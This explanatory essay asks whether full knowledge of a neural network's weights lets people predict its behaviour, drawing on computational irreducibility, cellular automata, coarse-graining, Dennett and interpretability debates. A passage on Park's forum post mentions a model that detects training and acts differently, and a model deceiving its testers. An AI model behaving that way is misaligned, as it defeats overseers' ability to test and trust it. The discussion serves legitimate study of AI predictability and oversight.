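# Whether a complete description of a neural network lets us predict what it will do

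## What a complete description of a neural network contains, and what it means to predict one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of a fixed sequence of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions, and adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the operations, and then an automatic procedure called training sets the weights by changing them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The language models behind chat assistants are neural networks with billions of weights.

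How much a complete description of a neural network helps someone predict what it will do depends on what the description contains and what sort of prediction they want. Anyone who has the network's files can print every weight and repeat every step of its arithmetic, yet its makers often find out what it does only by trying it. It does not follow from these facts that a network is mysterious in a way that ordinary machinery is not, or that its behaviour must be predictable.

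### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(0.5·x₁ + x₂)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's six weights are 1 and −1 inside the first bracket, 0.5 and 1 inside the second, and the multipliers 2 and −1 outside. Computing the output from an input is called a forward pass. At the input (1, 2), the first bracket is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second is 2.5, so the output is −2.5. At (1, 0), the brackets are 1 and 0.5, so the output is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

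Suppose only the sign of the output matters, because a positive output means "approve the loan". Someone who has the formula and has seen −2.5 at (1, 2) does not yet know the sign at (1, 0). The formula determines that sign, but finding it takes either a second forward pass or an analysis of the formula that covers many inputs at once. The analysis is easy for this network because each ReLU outputs either its bracketed expression or zero, which gives only four cases, and the network reduces to a linear expression in each.

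| x₁ − x₂ | 0.5·x₁ + x₂ | f equals | Sign of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | above 0 | 1.5·x₁ − 3·x₂ | positive if x₂ < x₁/2, negative if x₂ > x₁/2 |
| above 0 | 0 or below | 2·(x₁ − x₂) | positive |
| 0 or below | above 0 | −(0.5·x₁ + x₂) | negative |
| 0 or below | 0 or below | 0 | zero |

These four lines determine the sign for every possible input. But a network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ cases, one for each combination of passing and blocking, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations may never occur for any input, but finding out which ones do also takes computation.

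Training changes the weights by gradient descent. A loss function L measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones, and the gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. The update moves every weight a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η·∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights together, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose the trainer wants the small network to give 1 at (1, 0) instead of 1.5, uses the loss ½(f − 1)², and sets η to 0.1. The two outer multipliers go from 2 and −1 to 1.95 and −1.025, and the two weights on x₁ go from 1 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.55. The weights on x₂ don't change, since x₂ was 0. The output at (1, 0) falls to about 1.19, as intended. The network uses the same weights for every input, so the step also changes outputs the trainer didn't mean to change. At (1, 2), the output goes from −2.5 to about −2.61.

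### From arithmetic to text

Language models apply the same kind of arithmetic to text. Most of them are transformers, a network design that *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes in exact pseudocode. The pseudocode for a GPT-type model, including its training and use, takes fewer than 50 lines, while one self-contained C program takes about 2,000.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments, and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary. The number x[t] of the token at position t picks out a column of weights, to which the network adds another column for the position:

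e = W_e[:, x[t]] + W_p[:, t]

The resulting list of numbers then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a step called attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. From the current token it computes a query q, and from every token in the context a key kₜ and a value vₜ. The step returns the weighted sum Σ αₜ·vₜ, in which the share αₜ is proportional to exp(q·kₜ/√d), d being the length of the query. After attention comes a block of the same build as the small network above, with two matrices of weights and a bending function between them. At the top, a last matrix W_u and a function called softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

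P = softmax(W_u·X)

For text, the training loss is the sum of −log P over the tokens that actually came next in the training documents. It is small when the network gave those tokens high probability.

A forward pass therefore produces only probabilities, so a program has to run the network repeatedly to write a sentence. After each run, the program draws one token at random, with chances proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the token's probability, and appends it to the input. When τ, called the temperature, is near 0, the program nearly always picks the most probable token, and when τ is 1, it uses the probabilities unchanged. The draws usually come from a pseudo-random generator, which computes them from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws.

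### What belongs in the description

A complete description of a run consists of the architecture, all the weights, the arithmetic used, the input and any random seed. With these, someone can reproduce the run.

The architecture can include rules that do not appear in the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of Chinese models for contexts of a million tokens, in which the first several layers use a predefined hash function of each token's number to choose which blocks of weights process it. A complete description must also specify the arithmetic, because the formulas of Phuong and Hutter use real numbers of unlimited precision, while computers use limited precision. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes base models trained in bfloat16, a format that gives each number 16 bits, so the 32 billion weights of the larger model fill about 64 gigabytes.

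*Olmo 3* also shows how much a developer can disclose. The Allen Institute for AI released the final weights, the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Few commercial developers publish as much, but they hold the same material about their own models. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) define a training process by its architecture, dataset, objective, and learning rule with its starting weights. They write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and attribute the difficulty to complexity instead of opacity. The one unknown on their list is the process in the world that generated the data, because the trainer has samples from that process but no formula for it.

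A neural network can also be described below the level of its weights, as electrons moving through a chip. Chip designers leave a wide gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1, so small disturbances don't change the bits, and a vast number of different physical states carry out the same multiplication. Tracking every electron would take incomparably more work and, as long as the chip behaved to specification, would give the same output, so the mathematical description normally stands in for the physical one. It stops doing so when hardware fails, which is routine in large projects. Ettinger and colleagues include restarts after crashes in their training time, and an unstable cluster stretched one of their later stages over several days. Rounding is a subtler exception, because it can differ between machines that run the same formulas.

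### Four targets of prediction

The least ambitious goal is to predict the network's output for a single input, such as a particular prompt and seed. We can do this by running a forward pass or the generation loop.

Often people care more about an aggregate quantity, such as an average loss or the share of conversations in which a model gives dangerous advice. An aggregate must be defined over a stated population of inputs. For the small network, let x₁ and x₂ be independent draws from the standard bell curve. The usual way to find the average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing many inputs, running the network on each and averaging the results. We can also calculate the average from the weights without running the network. Each bracket follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread σ of √2 for one and √1.25 for the other, and the average of ReLU over such a curve is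 σ/√(2π). The average output is therefore (2·√2 − √1.25)/√(2π), or about 0.68. The share of positive outputs follows from the table above. The sign depends only on the direction of the point (x₁, x₂), and the positive directions cover 161.6 of 360 degrees, so about 45% of outputs are positive. A calculation like this from the weights, without sampled runs, is a mechanistic estimate. This one is exact because the network has a single layer of ReLUs. In a deeper network, the later layers receive numbers that no longer follow a bell curve, so the estimate needs approximations.

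A guarantee for all inputs is stronger than any average. For the small network, the last two lines of the table prove that the output is never positive when x₁ is at most x₂. Sampling could disprove such a guarantee with a single counterexample but could never prove it, because a network may fail on one input in a billion and still pass every test. Whether an average is enough depends on the use. One bad answer in a million may be acceptable in a translation tool but unacceptable in a system that an attacker can query until the bad answer appears.

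We may also want to predict what network a future training run will produce, or at least how well that network will perform. The description then contains the starting weights, the data in their order, and the learning rule and its settings, but not the final weights. The Olmo project is an example of how practitioners currently deal with this. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of the later training stages is underdeveloped, so they ran those stages several times with different settings. For one stage they tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. They had a complete description of each run in advance, but had to compare the results to find out which learning rate worked best.

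### Determined, derivable, affordable, cheaper than running

Arguments about predictability often shift between four claims. The first is that the outcome is determined, meaning that the starting state and the rules fix it, whether or not anyone can work it out. The second is that someone can derive the outcome from the description by a finite procedure. The third, stronger claim is that someone can derive it with existing resources in time to be useful, and only this counts as practical prediction. The fourth is that there is a shortcut, a derivation that takes substantially less computation than running the system.

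*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) shows that in both mathematics and physics an outcome can be determined without being predictable. A Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, follows its rules without any chance, yet no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will ever stop. In chaotic physical systems, nearby starting states lead to distant outcomes, so a long-range forecast would require knowing the starting state with infinite precision. Zwirn and Delahaye also observe that, for some computations, running the process may already be the fastest way to get its result.

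A neural network's starting state is a file of finite length, so describing it does not require infinite precision, though small differences between two runs can still matter. A forward pass always ends because the architecture fixes the number of operations, and a generation loop with a limit on its length also always ends, so undecidability does not apply to either. The outcome of a single run of this kind is therefore both determined and derivable, and the remaining dispute is about how much computation it takes to derive it.

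The computation needed for a prediction varies enormously with what is being predicted. Some tokenizers now have vocabularies of around 200,000 tokens. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives 196,608 for Solar Open, a model from the South Korean company Upstage, and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A vocabulary of that size allows about 10⁵³ different inputs of only ten tokens, and the number of possible million-token inputs has more than five million digits. In principle, we could determine exactly whether a property holds for all inputs by running the network on each one, but there are too many for anyone ever to do it that way.

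A shortcut can still require too much computation to be practical, as it would if it only halved 10⁵³ forward passes. But some shortcuts greatly reduce the work. In the small network, anyone who wants to know only whether the output is positive can start by comparing x₁ with x₂. If x₁ is not larger, the output is not positive, and no further arithmetic is needed.

Zwirn and Delahaye caution that a comparison of speed has to count steps, because running the same program in less time on a newer computer is not a shortcut. The comparison also has to cover a range of inputs. For any single finite result, the fastest program is one that prints the result, so the claim that no faster method exists for one particular output is trivially false.

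### Laplace's intelligence, and the copy he could not run

The classic picture of prediction from a complete description comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every thing in it at one instant, and that was vast enough to analyze these data. He wrote that for such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain" and the future would be as plain as the past (*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, English translation, 1902). He thought the path of an air molecule was as strictly regulated as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them came from human ignorance.

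Laplace took encouragement from astronomy. He described how Clairaut worked out the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Halley's comet and, after "immense calculations", forecast the date of its closest approach to the sun in 1759. This was a full shortcut, because the calculation was finished before the comet arrived and didn't require running a copy of the solar system. It worked because a few large bodies account for nearly all of a comet's path. Laplace did not suppose that anyone could do the same for the air, and he thought the human mind would always be infinitely far from the intelligence he had described.

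A complete description is much easier to obtain and use for a neural network than for the universe. Laplace's intelligence would need the state of the universe, which nobody has, and the true laws, which physicists are still looking for. The state of a network is a finite file, and its laws are a short program that its makers wrote. Most importantly, the description can be run. A programmer who understands nothing about the weights can load them on a second machine, feed in the same input and seed, and read off the output before the original machine has produced it. For *Olmo 3*'s larger model, this takes very roughly 64 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight, which a single modern graphics processor can do in a fraction of a second.

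So running a copy of the network is enough to predict a single output for a known input. Developers also test models this way before release. They run the network on chosen inputs and expect the released copy to behave the same way on them. These tests don't show how the network will behave on other inputs, which make up nearly all of the input space.

Long computations are also slow to predict by running a copy. Each pass of the generation loop needs the token from the pass before, so a text of a million tokens takes a million passes in sequence, and extra processors help only within each pass. A copy that starts at the same time as the original on equal hardware will finish no sooner. Training can take weeks. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors to get from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-weight reasoning model, at a cost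 they put at $2.75 million. Doing the same run first would not help a developer decide whether it is worth the money, because the developer would already have paid for it.

Running a copy also requires knowing the input. Many networks now work as agents, programs that search the web or operate other software, and whatever comes back becomes part of their next input. A description of the network does not include this outside information. The same difficulty arises in predicting any part of the physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the whole solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would, because the starlight had not yet arrived. The problem is especially acute for a copy in a test environment, because it receives the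 test's inputs rather than the world's. If the tester gives the copy the same live connections as the original, any harm the test was meant to predict can happen during the test.

Even a predictor with unlimited computing power can fail if it has to announce its prediction to the system it is predicting. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a machine designed to act against any prediction it receives about its behaviour. A simple example is a program that reads the word "yes" or "no" and prints the other one. The program is deterministic, and someone who withholds the prediction until it has run can be right every time. But an announced prediction is part of the program's input, and so part of the complete description on which the prediction must be based. Either answer will then be wrong, because the program prints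 the other one.

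## The view that the only way to find out is to run the network

Running a copy of a network predicts a single output, but only by repeating all of the network's computation. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur behind Mathematica, has argued since the 1980s that many systems are what he calls computationally irreducible, meaning that finding their state after n steps requires carrying out those steps or doing an equivalent amount of computation. If trained neural networks are among these systems, a complete description of a network lets us run it but do little else.

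### Two rules that differ in one entry

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each has a row of cells, which are either 0 or 1, and a rule that sets a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is its list of outcomes, ordered from pattern 111 down to 000, read as a binary number.

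Rule 30 is 00011110 in binary, so a cell becomes 1 when its neighbourhood is 100, 011, 010 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. Rule 158 is 10011110, which differs only in that 111 also gives 1. If row 0 is a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, both rules give 111 in row 1. The five neighbourhoods to look up for row 2 are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, for which rule 30 gives 11001 and rule 158 gives 11101.

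| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1110011 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 111011101 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 11100110011 |
| 6 | 1100100001001 | 1110111011101 |

The right-hand column has a formula, which Zwirn and Delahaye use as an example of a shortcut. If n is even, row n is n/2 copies of 1110 followed by a 1. If n is odd, it is 111 followed by (n − 1)/2 copies of 0011. Row 1,000,000 is therefore 500,000 copies of 1110 and a final 1. Computing it row by row would take about n² cell updates, or a trillion.

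Zwirn and Delahaye saw no comparable formula for rule 30, though parts of its pattern are easy to predict. From row 2 onwards, every row begins with 110, and the fourth cell from the left is 0 in even rows and 1 in odd ones. The fourth cell alternates because it depends on the second, third and fourth cells of the row before, which are 1, 0 and either value, and rule 30 turns 100 into 1 and 101 into 0. We therefore know that the fourth cell of row 1,000,000 is 0 without computing the rows in between. No such shortcut is known for the cells in the middle of the row.

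### From cellular automata to physics

Zwirn and Delahaye trace the general claim to Wolfram's 1985 paper "Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics", where he conjectured that most physical systems have no shortcut to their later states. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he supported this with his principle of computational equivalence. It holds, roughly, that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. To predict a system faster than it runs, a predictor needs some computational advantage over it. Astronomers have that advantage over a comet. Nobody has it over a swirling gas or rule 30 if the computations these systems perform are as sophisticated as those of the most powerful computer.

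The principle is a hypothesis, and its best-known support is rule 110 (01101110 in binary). Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal, meaning that from a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. But universality concerns what a system can do from a carefully prepared starting state. An ordinary laptop is universal too, and its output is easy to predict when it runs a program that prints 1110 over and over. Universality does limit general shortcuts, since Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no universal Turing machine can be sped up across all the programs it might run by more than a factor of about log² n, where n is the length of the input. A particular program may still have a large shortcut.

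### Why the term is hard to define

"No other way than to run it" could mean that no method is faster, or that every method has to pass through the same intermediate states. Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition of irreducibility that covers both. Requiring exactly the same states would be too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one, which would avoid the original states without saving any work. They also tried to define irreducibility by how complex each successive state is, but this fails for a process that returns only yes or no at each step, because a single bit is never complex, however much work went into computing it.

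Zwirn and Delahaye's definition compares programs instead. It starts with the fastest program that writes out all the rows in order, which takes time T(n) to reach row n. Another program approximates this one if, while computing row n, it writes down data from which a short extra calculation recovers each earlier row. "Short" means that the calculation's length becomes negligible relative to T(n)/n, the average time per row, as n grows. A rule is computationally irreducible if every program that can produce row n, for all n, approximates the row-by-row program. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that, for such a rule, no program can compute row n faster than the row-by-row program by more than a constant factor.

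The definition of irreducibility has to allow for that constant factor, because a programmer can pack many symbols into one and so replace any Turing machine that takes f(n) steps with another that takes ε·f(n) + n steps, for any fraction ε, however small. A claim of irreducibility is therefore only about how the work grows as n grows. An irreducible process can still have a program that runs a thousand times faster than the original, which in practice would be a shortcut.

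The result also depends on the machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs about n. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, adds that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster. These problems are artificially constructed, and he excludes them from his revised definition. He also reports that Reisinger and colleagues rewrote a game with reducible rules in an equivalent form that appears irreducible.

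Neither paper gives an explicit example that provably meets the definition. The 2011 list of candidates contains rules 30 and 110, the factorials, the prime numbers and the powers of 2 written in decimal. By 2013 Zwirn had pointed out that a program can get 3²ⁿ by multiplying 3ⁿ by itself, skipping most of the powers in between. The same shortcut works for powers of 2. Specialists looking for an irreducible function can miss a shortcut this simple, so failing to see one in a complicated pattern is weak evidence that none exists.

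The definition of computational irreducibility fits neural networks awkwardly, because it concerns processes with an nth state for every n, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. One could apply it to a generation loop that continues without limit, or to a family of ever larger networks. Until someone specifies what n stands for, "this network is computationally irreducible" has no exact meaning, although it may still be true that the only way to find out what the network will do is to run it.

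### Simple summaries of complicated systems

There may be a shortcut to some fact about row n even when there is no shortcut to the whole row. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such facts in all 256 elementary rules. They used coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed state with a summary that may follow simpler rules.

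They cut the row into blocks of N cells and gave every possible block a label, with several different blocks sharing the same one. Then they ran the rule N steps at a time. The labels form a valid summary only if a block's next label depends on nothing except its present label and those of its two neighbours. With A for the original rule, C for the labelling and B for the rule that the labels follow, the condition is

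C(Aᴺᵗ(row)) = Bᵗ(C(row))

for every starting row and every t. In words, running the original for N·t steps and then summarising must give the same result as summarising at the start and running the simpler rule for t steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted no approximations.

Rule 146 is their most instructive case. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 only when its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and the resulting pattern looks random. We can group the cells into blocks of three and label a block 1 if all its cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, and so only from nine three steps earlier. A block therefore gets the label 1 only if it and both its neighbours had the label 1 three steps earlier, which is rule 128, one of the simplest rules. So a solid run of 1s loses two cells at every step, and no new run of three or more ever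 forms. Someone who wants to know how long a long run will last can ignore the rest of the pattern.

Differences in the ignored detail do not die away. In a longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in rule 146's starting row without changing the labels. The difference in the detailed pattern spread without limit, but the labels stayed exactly the same.

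Israeli and Goldenfeld found a valid summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, which swap left with right or 0 with 1. Because the number of possible labellings grows very fast with block size, they could check every two-label scheme only up to blocks of four. They suspected that limited computing power explained the failures, and they argued that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-grained description at a large enough scale. The count of 16 dates from the mid-2000s, and the search for better methods has continued since then, as in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020).

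These results show that a system can be irreducible in detail and still be predictable in some respects, but they don't show that useful predictions are generally available. Of the 240 summaries, some are as complicated as the original rule, and some are empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld count rule 110 as proven irreducible because it is universal, whereas Zwirn and Delahaye, who ask about row n from a single starting 1, list it as unproved. The only simple summary that Israeli and Goldenfeld report for it relies on the fact that rule 110 never produces the block 01010. A label that records whether a block is 01010 will therefore always be 0 after the starting row, which is a correct prediction but not a useful one.

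Rule 184, a toy model of traffic in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty, gave a better result. Labelling each pair of cells by how many cars it holds gives a valid three-label rule, and the labels show where the jams are, which is what a traffic planner would want to know. We can't tell in advance from the general theory whether the summary someone needs of a neural network, such as whether it will ever help with a weapon, behaves like the jams in rule 184 or like the middle cells of rule 30.

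### What Wolfram found in small trainable systems

Wolfram applied his view to neural networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024). He began with a conventional network of about 100 weights, trained to reproduce a simple function with a few jumps, and then removed one feature after another to see what learning requires. The network still learned when each neuron took input from at most two others. He found that learning didn't require continuous numbers either.

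Wolfram's simplest models, which he calls rule arrays, are cellular automata in which every cell at every time step has its own choice between two rules, such as rule 4 and rule 146. These choices act like the weights in a network, and he trained them by trial and error. He flipped one choice at random, ran the array and kept the change if the result was no further from the target. This procedure easily produced a pattern that grows from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. He also trained arrays to compute the function from the start of the essay. The position of a black cell in the top row represented the input, and its position in the bottom row represented the output. After 50,000 attempted flips, the arrays almost always computed the function accurately.

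Different sequences of random flips produced different arrays, most of which looked tangled. Wolfram could construct a simple solution to the 50-step task himself by placing the second rule at one well-chosen spot, but random flips usually missed it. He saw the same with logical functions of three inputs, where the arrays he found by mutation were smaller than the readable ones he engineered, but he could see no plan in them.

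From this he concludes that training searches through the complicated behaviour that simple programs produce anyway and keeps whatever "happens to work", rather than building mechanisms. He compares training to building a wall from stones found in a field, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were there. On this view, someone could trace every step of a trained system's computation and still find no high-level account of why it gives the right answers. He also infers that to guarantee in advance what a system will do, its makers have to keep it computationally reducible, which prevents it from using the full power of computation.

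The experiments show that very simple discrete systems can learn by random mutation, and that the results vary from run to run and look complicated. Wolfram expects the trained arrays to be irreducible but does not prove it. Their appearance is poor evidence for it, because rule 146, one of the two rules in his first arrays, also looks random and yet has the simple summary that Israeli and Goldenfeld found. An array that mixes rule 146 with rule 4 may not have the same summary, but this would need to be checked.

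Generalizing from these arrays to language models is a bigger step still. Engineers train real networks by gradient descent, and Wolfram's results suggest that the training method affects how readable the outcome is. When he replaced random flips with the single most helpful change at each step, starting from a uniform array, he got what he describes as a very mechanical solution to a survival task, though the same method got stuck on the function task. The trade-off between understanding and power is also less clear in his examples than in his conclusion. The engineered arrays computed the same logical functions as the hard-to-read ones but needed more cells. It is unknown whether the extra size would be practical in a network with billions of weights.

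We can predict what an array will do without being able to explain how it works. Anyone who knows the function that an array has learned can state its output for an ordinary input without running the array, however complicated its inner workings. Wolfram also tried every possible starting row, including rows with many black cells, which the training had never used. The most common result was a blank row, followed by two values that the function takes, so the overall distribution of outputs still strongly reflected the training. But he could not find a simple description of which starting rows lead to which result, and small changes to a row could change the result.

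He allows for exceptions, which he calls pockets of computational reducibility. The fourth cell of rule 30 is a small one. In his view every irreducible system contains some, and the smooth curves engineers see when they plot the progress of large training runs may be an example. He doubts whether such regularities will concern anything people want to know about a network.

### How others have used the idea

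Soon afterwards, Dean W. Ball used Wolfram's argument in a policy essay, *On AI "Black Boxes"*, against lawmakers who want AI systems to be explainable. A US Senate roadmap for AI policy had suggested that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. Ball replies that neural networks are emergent orders, a term he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets. An emergent order arises without anyone designing it. Ball holds that such orders are almost always inscrutable, and he offers computational irreducibility as a way of expressing this. He therefore thinks regulations that require perfect explanations are unlikely to last.

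Ball equates the two ideas too quickly. His own examples of emergent order include crystals, and a crystal's regular lattice is a very simple summary of a huge number of atoms. His conclusion is also more moderate than his premise. He expects engineers to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", and denies only that they are certain to ever make them perfectly predictable. A regulator could do a lot with a network that was very predictable, even if not perfectly so.

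Peter S. Park had drawn a stronger conclusion in *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from late 2022. The post criticizes interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's internal data how it computes its answers. Park says that, in general, the most efficient way to predict a future AI with general abilities that acts in the world is to run it in the exact environment where it will operate, and that its internal data provide no faster method. He compares the AI and its surroundings to an ecosystem, and quotes the ecologists Beckage and colleagues, who argue that ecosystems, unlike planetary orbits, are often computationally irreducible. As a warning, he cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its parts, which he considers a failure that irreducibility made predictable.

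Park thinks that coarse models, such as those of game theory, can remain accurate in new conditions if their first principles are roughly right, but that they will predict little. His example from biology is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. The principle is precise but covers only one of countless traits. He therefore favours simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions open to an AI.

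The replies under the post mostly accept that nobody will predict an advanced AI's every action without running it. A commenter named Erik argued that this doesn't rule out the important predictions. Nobody can list the moves that the chess program AlphaZero will make without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can say "it's going to win". Similarly, researchers might find a part of a network that checks whether the network is still in training, and see that the network's behaviour changes sharply when they alter the result of the check. Park answered that this would take extreme luck, and that safe experiments would yield information faster. Erik replied that experiments are weakest in the most dangerous cases. To learn from behaviour alone whether a model is deceiving its testers, the testers have to give it a chance to act on the deception, or fool it into believing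 it has one.

Another commenter, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, disputed the comparison with brains. Unlike a neuroscientist, a researcher studying a neural network can read every weight and intermediate value exactly, knows the learning rule and the training data, and can repeat an experiment on identical copies. Beren also thought that bad management and inflated goals might explain the Human Brain Project's troubles. In reply, Park restated his main point as scepticism that interpretability would advance fast enough. Irreducibility does little to support this forecast about the field's progress.

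A commenter named Beth objected that if complexity ruled out useful simple models, people would be unpredictable, yet one can predict a great deal about them from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park completely agreed. He said he had meant that intentions are hard to infer from a brain, and that a model built from internal data might fail in an environment where nobody had tested it.

Park had sometimes asked for models that are likely to be valid in new environments and sometimes for models that are guaranteed to be. The commenter noted that nearly every science lacks such guarantees, and that coarse models still do well in chemistry and badly in ecology. Predictability is a matter of degree, but the word "irreducible" implies that it is all or nothing. Replying to another critic, Esben, Park kept to the stricter standard. He wrote that a model of an AI's deceptive intent is guaranteed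 only for the environments in which researchers have tested it, and that they could not create a test world in which someone has broken RSA encryption. But a tester who runs the network can't create that world either, so running the network also fails to meet this standard.

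## The view that weights are the wrong level of description

Wolfram's argument is about how much computation prediction takes, since a predictor with enough computing power could always run the system. Some physicists, philosophers and neuroscientists raise an objection that would stand even if computing power were unlimited. They hold that a list of weights, like a list of particle positions, leaves out the patterns people use to predict and explain things. On this view, someone could calculate every output of a network and still not know what it was doing.

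### Anderson's molecules and Dennett's Martians

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the best-known version of the argument for natural science in *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson, who studied large collections of atoms, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws. But he denied what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws could reconstruct the universe from them.

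One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, which has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Chemists describe the molecule as a pyramid, but the pyramid turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, and in quantum mechanics the only state that stays the same over time is an equal mixture of both pyramids. Anderson challenged his readers to predict this flipping from the fundamental laws without first thinking of a pyramid. Larger molecules, such as a sugar with about 40 atoms, don't flip, so chemists can ignore the symmetry of the underlying laws. He also pointed out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, 30 years before anyone explained it.

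These examples show that people find it very hard to derive the behaviour from the laws, but the laws didn't give wrong answers, and physicists eventually used them to explain superconductivity. Anderson also cautioned that there may be no useful parallel between his simple cases and the truly complex ones in biology and culture.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made an argument that grants the predictor unlimited ability. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it works as its makers intended, which is how anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its goals, given its beliefs.

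In *True Believers*, Dennett answers an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything on Wall Street from its particles, without any idea of brokers or bids. If a broker phones in an order for 500 shares, the Martians can forecast each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern.

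Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the phone, and the human hears her tell her husband to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss home for dinner. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by tracking an enormous number of particles, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

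In *Real Patterns*, Dennett calls a pattern in data real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a full list of it. His main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. One arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, reappears one square farther along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that after 4,000 steps the glider will have moved 1,000 squares, as long as it meets nothing.

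### Short programs and long lists of weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, ask whether trained networks have short descriptions of this kind. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but its makers can't say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

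Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, and any small set leaves out many others that would still improve play. They reported in 2019 that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand the compressed versions either. They attribute this to the world itself, which is full of facts that adults know but that no one could work out from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

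This argument also counts against the idea that a better description must exist at a higher level than the weights. A few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, can summarize a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. But each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Lillicrap and Kording therefore doubt that a compact account of a brain's computations could work for complicated tasks, and they advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn instead.

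The learning procedure is compact partly because it leaves out what the network learned. The same 100 lines could produce a network that sorts X-rays. They are useful for building or modifying a network, but they don't show whether it will label a particular photograph a cat. To predict that, one would also need the training data and have to run the training.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott use compression to argue against mechanistic interpretability, the interpretability research that starts from a network's individual parts. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they argue, engineers could probably make the model much smaller. A short explanation will also omit unusual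 cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

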